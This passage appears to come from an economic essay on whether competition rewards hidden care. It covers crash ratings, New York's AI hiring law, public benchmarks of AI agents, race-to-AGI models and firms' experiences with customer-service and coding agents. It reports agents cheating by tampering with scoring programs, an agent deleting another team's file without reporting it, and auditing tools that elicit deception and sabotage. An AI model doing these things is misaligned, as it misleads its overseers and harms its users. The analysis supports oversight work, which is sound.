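Crash-test ratings for cars directly measure what happens in an accident. Euro NCAP, a new European crash-test program, published its first ratings in February 1997, for seven small cars. None earned four stars for protecting the people inside, and carmakers objected that the tests were too severe for any car to do so. The Volvo S40 earned four stars five months later.

Volvo could not have redesigned a car in five months, so this mainly showed that the standard was achievable. Later results are better evidence that carmakers responded. In 2001, the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, and high ratings then became common. The Rover 100, a 1980 design, had earned one star in the first round, and Rover stopped making it within a year.

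Euro NCAP also rated how well cars protected pedestrians, but carmakers improved much more slowly on that rating. Buyers can see both ratings but benefit personally only from occupant protection, and publishing the ratings could not make them pay for other people's safety. In 2009, Euro NCAP combined the ratings so that a carmaker could no longer get the best overall score while neglecting pedestrians.

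The American insurers' institute, IIHS, found a different problem, which was that cars with good ratings could do badly in a similar crash that it didn't rate. In 2012, it introduced a test in which the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. It first tested eleven midsize luxury cars, and only three did well. Manufacturers then strengthened many of their designs, and ratings improved. In 2016, IIHS ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating, and the Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor.

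The manufacturers may have had honest reasons for favoring the driver's side. Many cars on the road carry no front passenger, and IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. But buyers could easily have taken a good rating to mean that both sides were strong. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and ten of the first thirteen midsize cars earned a good rating.

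Firms tend to improve what a rating measures, which may be only part of what customers want. If a public rating counted only Birch's bad payments, Birch could improve its rating by moving staff from checking tax categories to checking payments, but its clients' tax returns would get worse.

A rater can make the test less predictable, but the penalty for failing then has to be larger. Suppose strengthening each side of a car costs $50, and a poor rating costs the manufacturer $80 a car in lost sales. If the test always hits the driver's side, the manufacturer strengthens that side. If the test hits either side with equal probability, strengthening both costs $100, and strengthening one costs $50 plus an even chance of losing $80, or $90 on average. The manufacturer therefore strengthens neither and loses $80. It will strengthen both only if a poor rating costs more than $100. A surprise inspection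 of agents could fail in the same way if the penalty for a poor result were too small.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires disclosure from employers that use AI software to help choose whom to hire or promote. Every year, an independent auditor must measure whether the tool selects people of different races and sexes at different rates. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no maximum difference between groups. It relies on applicants to avoid employers whose results look bad, which should push employers toward fairer tools.

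Five months later, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

The students couldn't tell whether most employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers used identical software, the law might cover only the one that gave the score more weight. Each employer decides whether the law covers it, and an outsider has no formal way to challenge the decision.

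An employer without an audit on its website might therefore have no such tool, or might have decided that the law did not cover it. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or have seen the results and decided to withhold them. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

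An example shows how much this weakens the law. Suppose half of employers use no covered tool, a quarter use a fair one and a quarter use a biased one, and only those with fair tools publish audits. A third of the employers that publish nothing then use a biased tool, compared with a quarter of all employers. An applicant who avoided every employer that published nothing would give up three quarters of the jobs, most of them at employers that don't use a biased tool. If employers without a covered tool had to post a signed statement saying so, only those with biased tools would publish nothing.

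Employers could also save money by not publishing an audit. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* found that companies also feared people would misunderstand the statistics. In nearly all the published audits, the less-selected groups were chosen at more than 80 percent of the rate of the most-selected group, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. This could mean that most tools are fair, or that employers with worse figures did not publish them.

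The city's consumer and worker protection agency relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. The city also kept no central collection of audits, so comparing employers meant searching their websites one at a time.

The state comptroller's office later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's reviews. Employsome, a website about employment, reports that three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline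 about hiring tools went to the wrong place and never reached the agency.

The city examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. If all 17 were real, the city caught about 6 percent of them. At that rate, even the maximum fine for a year would have an expected cost of only about $32,000 for a noncompliant company that the city examined, and less for one that it might never examine. AI Audits USA reports that the agency has since promised to look for violations itself instead of waiting for complaints.

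Local Law 144 is therefore weak evidence about what happens when outsiders can see how carefully firms use AI, because outsiders mostly still couldn't. In New York, the employer decided whether the law applied, hired the auditor and posted the result, whereas in Los Angeles the county decided which restaurants to inspect, graded them and printed the cards.

### Ratings of models and their developers

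Public ratings of AI itself are further along. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with 17 benchmarks that reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work instead of completing the task. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

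The table shows some of Gray Swan's test results. The last column is an illustration, not a test result. It assumes that a reviewer at the user firm catches nine in ten cases.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Left after review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 0.8% |
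| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 6.3% |

The differences among the top models are uncertain, since the range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. A firm that picks Gemini 3.8 Flash over GPT-6.2 Astra for unsupervised work is taking a risk that its clients could now look up if they knew which model it used.

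But the tracker rates models, not how carefully firms use them. In the table, a firm that reviews the work of Claude Fable 5.2 lets through half as much cheating as one that uses GPT-6.2 Astra unchecked. Alder and Birch use the same agent, so they would have the same rating. Real tasks may also offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the test scenarios. And a bookkeeper who spots a wrong payment might miss a deleted file.

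Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" among developers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether it will. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which should make it harder to improve only what is tested. It also publishes several ratings. Google's newest Gemini models did worse than the leaders on cheating but were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Both ratings matter to anyone choosing an agent to read invoices from strangers.

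Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. A developer that disliked its public rating could take that business elsewhere, which gives Gray Swan a reason to rate leniently. Private auditors have the same incentive, but Gray Swan publishes its data, so outsiders can at least compare its results with those of other testers.

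The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when the researchers reused the same 100 questions and invited developers to submit information. In the December 2025 edition, they introduced new questions and scored some companies for the first time, and the average fell to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

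The fall suggests that some of the earlier improvement was specific to the questions that developers knew were coming. It does not show that developers became more secretive, because the questions and the companies had changed. Five leading developers, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead. If so, a public ranking may improve the worst developers without starting a race among the best.

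Like the AI Agent Index, the Transparency Index covers disclosure by developers. IBM's score of 95 does not mean that its models are safer than a rival's, and a client of a firm that uses those models cannot tell from the score whether anyone checks the models' work.

### What the law makes user firms reveal

Governments have begun to require user firms ("deployers" in the European Union's AI Act) to disclose some information themselves. The table lists the main rules in force in late 2026.

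| Rule | What it makes visible | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency duties (August 2026) | Realistic fake images, audio and video; AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility; the use of emotion recognition | The audience, or the people the system analyzes |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended (January 2026) | That an employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal | Applicants and employees |
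| Local Law 144, New York City (July 2023) | Selection rates by race and sex; that the employer uses the tool | The public; applicants |
| California's employment regulations (October 2025) | Four years of records from automated hiring and employment decisions | State investigators and people who sue |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (January 2026) | What a system is for, how the firm monitors it and what safeguards it has | The state attorney general, on demand after a complaint |
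| Utah's AI disclosure law (2024, amended 2025) | That a customer is dealing with generative AI | Customers who ask; clients of licensed professionals in high-risk conversations |

Most of the rules that require firms to tell customers, applicants or the public about their use of AI cover only whether they use it, not how carefully. Such disclosure is still useful, because careful firms no longer have to be the first to admit using AI. But clients who learn that both Alder and Birch use agents still don't know which of them has a bookkeeper checking the payments.

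The EU's rule on text comes closer to showing how careful a firm is. A news site must label an AI-written article about an election unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. By leaving an article unlabeled, the site therefore implies that a person wrote or reviewed it. But readers can't verify this, and a site that publishes hundreds of articles a day might count a two-second glance as a review.

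The Texas law can produce more useful information, since a firm may have to explain its monitoring and safeguards. But the explanation goes to the attorney general, and only after someone complains. As in New York, people who don't know that an AI system affected them are unlikely to complain. California's records could reveal a great deal about an employer's practice, but mostly after a dispute has begun. These rules help more with attribution than with customers' choices, and they make it harder for a firm to claim later that it had been careful.

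The AI Act's strictest duties for user firms have not yet taken effect. They apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and managing critical infrastructure. A firm that uses such a system will have to monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The firm will also have to tell workers before using the system on them, and people when the system helps make decisions about them. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to postpone these duties from August of that year to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

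Incident reports under the Act go mostly to officials. A user firm that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system will have to notify the system's provider and the authorities, and the provider will have to report it to a regulator, normally within 15 days. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Clients benefit from these reports only if officials act on them or publish what they learn, and reports about developers might contain nothing about a particular user firm.

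None of this would help a client choose between Alder and Birch. Paying a company's bills is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the American rules in the table mainly concern employment decisions, conversations with AI and investigations after a complaint.

A bookkeeping equivalent of the Los Angeles grade would need an inspector who tests what the firm does. The inspector could plant 20 bad invoices at random times, mixing different kinds of error so that firms couldn't prepare for just one, and give an A to any firm that stopped at least 17. A firm whose reviewers catch 90 percent of errors would earn an A about 87 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for a firm whose reviewers catch 70 percent. Birch could earn an A only by hiring a bookkeeper, and the inspector would have to return often to make sure that Birch still employed one.

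## When buyers can see care and competition still erodes it

Suppose every bookkeeping firm displayed an accurate grade in its window and every client read it. Birch would still hire a bookkeeper only if clients would pay enough for the better grade. People will usually pay to avoid losses themselves, but they may pay little to prevent losses to others.

### Harm to people who are not customers

In the earlier example, care costs a firm 20 per job and is worth 55 to the buyer, so providing it is profitable once buyers have more than about a 36 percent chance of seeing it. Care is worth 55 to the buyer only if the buyer would otherwise bear all the harm it prevents. If only a fifth of that harm would fall on the buyer, the buyer will pay 11 more for careful work. A firm that checks its agents then loses 9 per job even if every buyer can see the checks, although the checks prevent 55 worth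 of harm per job.

| Share of the harm that falls on the buyer | What the buyer would pay for care | Visibility at which care pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 41.25 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 27.50 | 0.73 |
| 36% | 20 | 1 |
| 20% | 11 | None is high enough |

How much of the harm falls on outsiders depends on what the agent does. When Birch's agent pays the wrong account, the client usually still owes the supplier, so the client bears most of the loss. An employer whose agent rejects a good applicant can hire someone else, but the applicant loses the job. A debt-collection agent can pursue the wrong person, and an agent that handles customer records can leak the details of people who have never heard of the firm running it. Agents can also damage other organizations' systems, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

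Some buyers pay to protect others. People buy dolphin-friendly tuna even though the protection doesn't benefit them, and a large company may worry about bad publicity from a careless supplier. In the last row of the table, care would be profitable at full visibility if buyers valued each dollar of outsiders' losses at a little over 20 cents. But carmakers improved slowly on Euro NCAP's pedestrian ratings, which suggests that buyers' concern for strangers is often weak.

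Having to compensate outsiders also gives a firm a reason to protect them. The firm in the last row would take care if it expected to pay for about 20 percent of outsiders' losses under full visibility, or about 45 percent under no visibility. Either way, the victims need to find out which firm harmed them.

Making firms pay for all the harm they cause could make them too cautious, because they rarely keep all the benefit. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study a single AI developer deciding when to launch a product. They find that its incentives match society's when the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it keeps, so a developer that keeps half the benefit should pay for half the harm. They also show that this rule can fail when the developer has a rival.

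### Races to be first

In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms each have a new AI product that might be unsafe. Each can launch at once or spend a period testing first. An early launch reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws a product that causes harm. A firm that launches a safe product before its rival keeps more than half the market after the rival enters.

Suppose a safe product earns 100 a period for a firm that has the market to itself. Each product has a one in five chance of being unsafe, and launching an unsafe one costs the firm 450, so an untested launch loses 10 on average in the first period. Testing is perfect, so a firm that waits to test never launches an unsafe product. The two firms' products are fairly similar, so the chance that both are safe is 72 percent. A firm that launches first keeps 70 percent of the market. The table gives one firm's expected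 profit over two periods.

| | Rival tests first | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests first** | 44 | 29.6 |
| **Firm launches at once** | 48.4 | 39 |

Each firm earns more by launching at once, whatever its rival does. So both skip the test and earn 39, although they would have earned 44 if both had waited. Better testing can't solve the problem, because the test is already perfect.

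The outcome depends on the size of the first firm's advantage. With these numbers, both firms test if the first to launch would keep less than about 57 percent of the market, and both launch at once if it would keep more than about 64 percent. In between, each firm waits if it expects the other to wait and launches if it expects the other to launch. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". They also find that, with perfect tests, the race becomes more likely as the two products become more alike. If both products are probably safe, each firm will probably face a rival later, so it has more to gain from a head start. Firms that build their agents on the same model may be in this position.

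The model suggests a problem with rewarding a good safety record. Choi and colleagues note that the first firm's larger share can also represent a premium for a product that has proved safe in use. If customers pay such a premium, a firm can earn it sooner by trying out its product on the public. The model doesn't directly test what happens when buyers can see care, because test results stay private and buyers don't choose between a tested product and an untested one.

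Competition can also make firms too slow. When tests are poor and the products are very similar, a firm learns more from its rival's launch than from its own test. Each firm then wants the other to go first, and they may launch later than would be best for the two together. Alder might similarly let Birch try a new agent for a year and adopt it only if Birch's clients have no trouble.

### Racing toward a shared disaster

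In the most extreme races, the winner's carelessness harms the losers too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. The more companies there are, the more of the industry's resources go to speed and the greater the risk of disaster. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It may also improve safety when there are few companies, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

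Once there are enough companies, they race to build AGI even though its expected value is negative. Suppose five companies are racing, and the winner gains 100 if all goes well. There is a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 100, whether or not it took part. Building AGI is worth −20 on average even to the winner. But the others will build it anyway, so a company that stays out can expect to lose 60, while one that joins has a one in five chance of winning and can expect to lose 52.

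The expected loss from catastrophe is 60 in both cases, so it does not affect the decision, and it would not even if it were ten times as large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument about the timing of deployment, where a risk that every player bears cancels out. The argument is weaker if a company's own speed adds to the risk, because the company can then reduce its expected loss by slowing down.

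Gan (2026) models that situation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and asks what safety audits would change. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require the companies to publish audit results. It also does not address the pace of AI development.

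In Gan's main example, three developers each start by spending 5 percent of their computing power on safety research and 50 percent on making models more capable.

| | Chance of catastrophe with 5% on safety | With 25% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 75% | 54% |
| A common limit on capability research | 6% | 4% |

When the racing developers raise safety research to 25 percent, they also raise capability research to 75 percent, which is all they have left. Safety research makes speed less dangerous, and being first is still as valuable, so developers offset part of the added safety by racing faster. Even if audits made every developer put more effort into safety, the reason to race would remain.

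Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition to match how fast the developers race in it, so these percentages are not forecasts. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, a common limit reduces it to about 4 percent, a much smaller but still substantial benefit.

One developer's restraint helps in both models, but less than a rule for everyone would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a believable commitment to caution leads rivals to slow down too. In Gan's example, if one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. This achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common limit would.

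### Seeing a rival's progress

Competitors also watch one another, and what they can see may have little to do with care. If Birch starts paying bills on the day they arrive, Alder's manager will soon hear about it from clients. The manager will then feel pressure to match Birch's speed, but can't see whether Birch still checks anything.

In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. Teams trade performance for safety, the best performer wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner kept. Suppose there are two teams, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If they can see each other's capability, the leader can give up only as much performance for safety as its lead allows. On a scale where 1 is completely safe, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster and a lead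 of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance, so the danger is greatest when the teams are nearly level.

In that model, the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck and find that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners when they learn they are close. Public knowledge of capability is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead almost guarantees victory, and in other races it is often safer.

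Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason for openness. In their model, two firms can agree to advance no faster than safety research, with each ready to race if the other does. Such an agreement is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they deploy it. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a firm that races in secret for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can respond.

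How much this secrecy matters depends on the risk. When the risk is low, firms race even if they would detect cheating quickly. When it is high enough, they can sustain restraint however long detection takes, because racing would endanger their own profits. At intermediate risk, they can sustain restraint only if detection is quick. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could speed up detection by tracking progress inside the companies.

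These results are compatible because they involve different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is, which may tempt them to take less care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has kept its promise to slow down, so the rival's progress is evidence of whether it is taking care.

### When visible checks replace hidden ones

Care has many parts, and clients may see only some of them. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when someone does several tasks and only some are easy to measure, strong financial rewards for those tasks can draw time and attention away from the others. A school that pays teachers for test scores, for example, may get less of the teaching that tests don't capture.

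Alder could have this problem if clients began to choose firms by how many payments a person approves. Suppose a typical client has 200 small payments a month, averaging $200, besides its 40 important ones, averaging $10,000. Alder's bookkeeper spends two hours a month on the important payments. To impress clients, Alder has the bookkeeper approve all 240 in the same two hours, which leaves 30 seconds for each. Suppose a 30-second check catches only three in ten errors.

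| | Approve important payments | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals a month | 40 | 240 |
| Time for each | 3 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Errors caught among the payments reviewed | 90% | 30% |
| Client's expected loss a year | $480 | $1,850 |

The client sees six times as many approvals, and its expected loss almost quadruples. Nobody at Alder has to be lazy or dishonest for this to happen. The bookkeeper works the same hours as before, and the log accurately records 240 approvals.

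Holmström and Milgrom's theory suggests rewarding a visible task less strongly when it competes for time with an important task that is hard to measure. Clients might therefore do better to ignore the number of approvals than to choose a firm by it. A measure that covers both quantity and attention would be better still, such as the share of planted bad invoices that the bookkeeper stops. The problem also goes away if the visible work supports the hidden work. For instance, a clear log of what the agent did can reassure clients and make the bookkeeper's review easier.

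### The dispute over AI developers

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition is already making AI developers more careful. He says pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. His main example is Petri, an auditing agent from Anthropic that puts a model through long, realistic scenarios and tries to elicit deception, sabotage and other bad behavior. Another model then scores the results. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, with progress at Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

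This is encouraging evidence about the leading companies. A score gives engineers something to improve and lets them see whether a change worked. The trend is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement, because xAI faced the same competition and, by Rinehart's own account, was "a different story altogether." Developers may also improve what the auditor tests more than what it misses, much as Alder improved its number of approvals. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become far more capable.

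In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepts that competition can lead to some improvements, as when customers complain that a model is unreliable and its developer hurries to fix it. But pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer is safe enough. Adler points to Meta, which published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, and argues for minimum safety practices that would "lift up the floor".

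The distinction matters most when one developer's failure could harm everyone. Suppose nine of ten developers cut their yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, while the tenth stays at 10 percent. The average risk per developer falls by almost half, and the chance that at least one has an accident falls from 25 to 14 percent. But that chance can't fall below 10 percent, however careful the nine become.

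Rinehart and Adler could therefore both be right, since Rinehart is mainly describing the leaders and Adler is worried about the laggards. Gray Swan's cheating tests fit both views. The leaders' results show that developers can build agents that rarely cheat, but xAI still sold one that cheated in about half of its runs. Competition should work best on faults that annoy paying customers, who experience the faults themselves and can leave.

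Anthropic now also wants a minimum standard. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Amodei writes that transparency laws and other measures the company earlier supported "are not enough". Such proposals may be self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may favor common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, and critics warn that regulation could protect established companies from new rivals.

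### Care that lasts without being seen

Some people and organizations stay careful even when nobody can see it. In the laboratory market described earlier, about a quarter of sellers treated every buyer properly even though cheating would have earned them more. Professions try to make such behavior more common. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that patients can't judge medical care, so they rely on the expectation that doctors will put patients' welfare ahead of profit. Doctors were also not supposed to advertise or compete openly on price, which protected them from some of the pressure to cut corners.

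Licensing gives professionals a personal reason to meet that expectation. A firm keeps the money it saves by skipping checks, but an accountant who signs off on work without reading it could lose their career, so they may refuse even when the firm would gain. This protection disappears if the firm can replace the accountant with an agent. Birch has no bookkeeper who might refuse out of conscience or fear of losing a license, so licensing would protect its clients only if the law required a licensed person to take responsibility for the payments.

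Nonprofit status also weakens the temptation. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained that a nonprofit may not distribute its profits to the people who control it. Its managers therefore gain less by secretly lowering quality, which gives customers who can't judge quality a reason to prefer a nonprofit.

A nonprofit still has to cover its costs. In the market where only careless firms remained, the price was 45 a job, while careful work cost 60. At that price, a careful nonprofit would need either a subsidy of 15 a job or clients who trusted it more than its rivals. Clients who could see that an organization was a nonprofit, but not whether it checked its agents' work, would pay 60 if they thought there was at least a 27 percent chance that it did.

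That trust can fail if managers use the savings to raise their own salaries, or if the organization needs more money than donors will give. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm four years later to raise capital. A small bookkeeping nonprofit would need far less money, but it would still have to pay its bookkeepers while competing with firms that employed no bookkeepers.

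## What the theory predicts for different uses of agents

According to the theory of hidden quality, how strongly competition rewards care depends on what the agent is doing. A shopper whose order arrives in the wrong size knows within days, while a government department that buys a long report may never learn that one of its sources doesn't exist.

### Five questions

| Question | Why the answer matters |
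|---|---|
| Does the buyer notice a failure? | A client who never sees a mistake has no reason to leave |
| How soon? | The firm keeps saving on checks until the failure surfaces |
| Can the buyer trace it to the firm? | Otherwise the buyer may blame bad luck, another company or the whole industry |
| Does the buyer bear the loss? | People pay more to avoid their own losses than other people's |
| Will the buyer purchase again? | A firm with no future sales to lose has less to fear from a disappointed client |

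A firm can profit from dropping its checks if just one of the conditions for losing a client's business is unlikely to be met. Suppose dropping them saves the firm 20 a year on each client but is certain to cause a failure that could cost it 190 in future profit. It loses that profit only if the client notices the failure, traces it to the firm, bears enough of the loss to mind and would otherwise have come back. If each of these is independently 80 percent likely, the chance of all four is 41 percent and the expected loss is about 78, so the firm keeps its checks. If just one of the four falls to 5 percent, the expected loss is about 5 and the firm drops them.

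Delay works differently because the savings from skipping checks accumulate. With all four chances back at 80 percent, a firm whose failures surfaced only after five years would save about 90 in the meantime, at an interest rate of about 5 percent. Its expected loss would be about 61, so it would drop its checks.

A firm that pays for its own mistakes has a reason to be careful even if no client notices them, and regulators and courts can act for people who can't protect themselves. The table includes these influences where they are likely to matter. Better agents should raise the autonomy norm in every use, so the last column covers whether the norm will rise faster than improvements in the agents would justify.

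| Use | Notices a failure? | How soon? | Traces it to the firm? | Bears the loss? | Buys again? | Predicted autonomy norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Usually | Minutes to days | Yes | Mostly | Often | Rises for easy questions; people stay available for hard ones |
| Software development | Outages yes, security flaws rarely | Minutes for outages, perhaps years for flaws | To the firm, seldom to its agents | Shares it with the firm | Often | Falls for critical systems after outages; rises where flaws stay hidden |
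| Consultancy reports | Rarely | Months, if ever | Yes | Partly | Often | Rises, especially for unpublished reports |
| Health insurance claims | Sees the refusal, not the review behind it | Months to learn that it was wrong | To the insurer, seldom to the practice | Yes | Often has little choice | Rises until regulators or courts intervene |
| Payments and shopping | Wrong goods yes, poor value rarely | Days | Often unclear which firm is at fault | Depends on refunds | Often | Rises for small purchases; stays low for large payments |

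By the same reasoning, the theory would predict much more care with robotaxis, whose crashes are public and easy to trace, than with hiring software, where rejected applicants rarely know what happened.

### Customer service

People who contact customer service soon find out if an agent can't help them, and they know which company to blame. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, seems to have learned this from experience. In 2024, it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025, it was recruiting people again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers needed to know that "there will be always a human if you want" (Fortune, 2025). He later conceded that Klarna had focused too much on cost, according to Customer Experience Dive.

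Klarna's autonomy norm did not fall with this move, although many headlines treated the move as a retreat from AI. Siemiatkowski said in Kantrowitz's *Klarna CEO* (2025) that the headlines were wrong and that AI was getting more of the customer service work. By November, he put the assistant's output at that of 853 full-time agents and its savings at $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna has cut its workforce from 7,000 to 3,000 and expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. It now describes human help as a "VIP experience" and leaves easy questions to the assistant.

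Klarna's case therefore fits the prediction in the table fairly well, but it contradicts the popular story that bad service forces companies to give up on AI. Any customer can find out whether a person is available by asking for one. It is much harder to find out how often the assistant gives a wrong answer that sounds right, and Klarna's announcements don't show whether it started checking the assistant's answers more carefully.

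Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's four largest banks, reversed course faster. In July 2025, it announced that an AI "voice bot" would replace 45 customer service jobs. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the bank claimed the bot had reduced the number of calls, while its staff could see that calls were increasing. The bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and within weeks the bank agreed to keep the jobs and apologized. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

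In this case, employees exposed the problem, and the five questions don't cover them. Callers may have noticed longer waits, but only the staff knew that the bank's explanation was wrong. They also had a strong interest in pressing the point and a union that could do it. The bank misjudged how much work the bot could take over, which is a different failure from letting it make unchecked errors. The bank continued to automate after the reversal. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported in July 2026 that the bank was extending an agent that directs customers to the right kind of support. In November, the heads of all four big banks faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

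Other companies have changed course more quietly. The Washington Times (2026) reported that customer complaints had led online retailers and financial technology companies to rehire some of the people they had replaced with AI. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will hire people for similar work under different job titles. But Gartner also says that most of the recent cuts were partly due to the wider economy, so rehiring may partly reflect better business conditions rather than disappointment with AI.

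A company sometimes has to pay for its chatbot's wrong answers. CMSWire cites Air Canada, which was liable for incorrect information that its chatbot gave a passenger. This liability gives an airline a reason to check its chatbot's answers even for passengers who will never fly with it again.

### Software development

When software fails, customers may notice within minutes without knowing that an AI agent was involved. Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes an internal briefing note that listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were not yet fully established.

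Amazon disputes much of this account. It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the note originally linked AI-assisted changes to a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. If the original note was right, the problem had lasted for months before the worst week forced Amazon to respond.

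Outsiders also can't be sure whether Amazon changed its rules in response, even after worldwide press coverage and leaked documents. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the website's infrastructure, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site. The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, but Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement.

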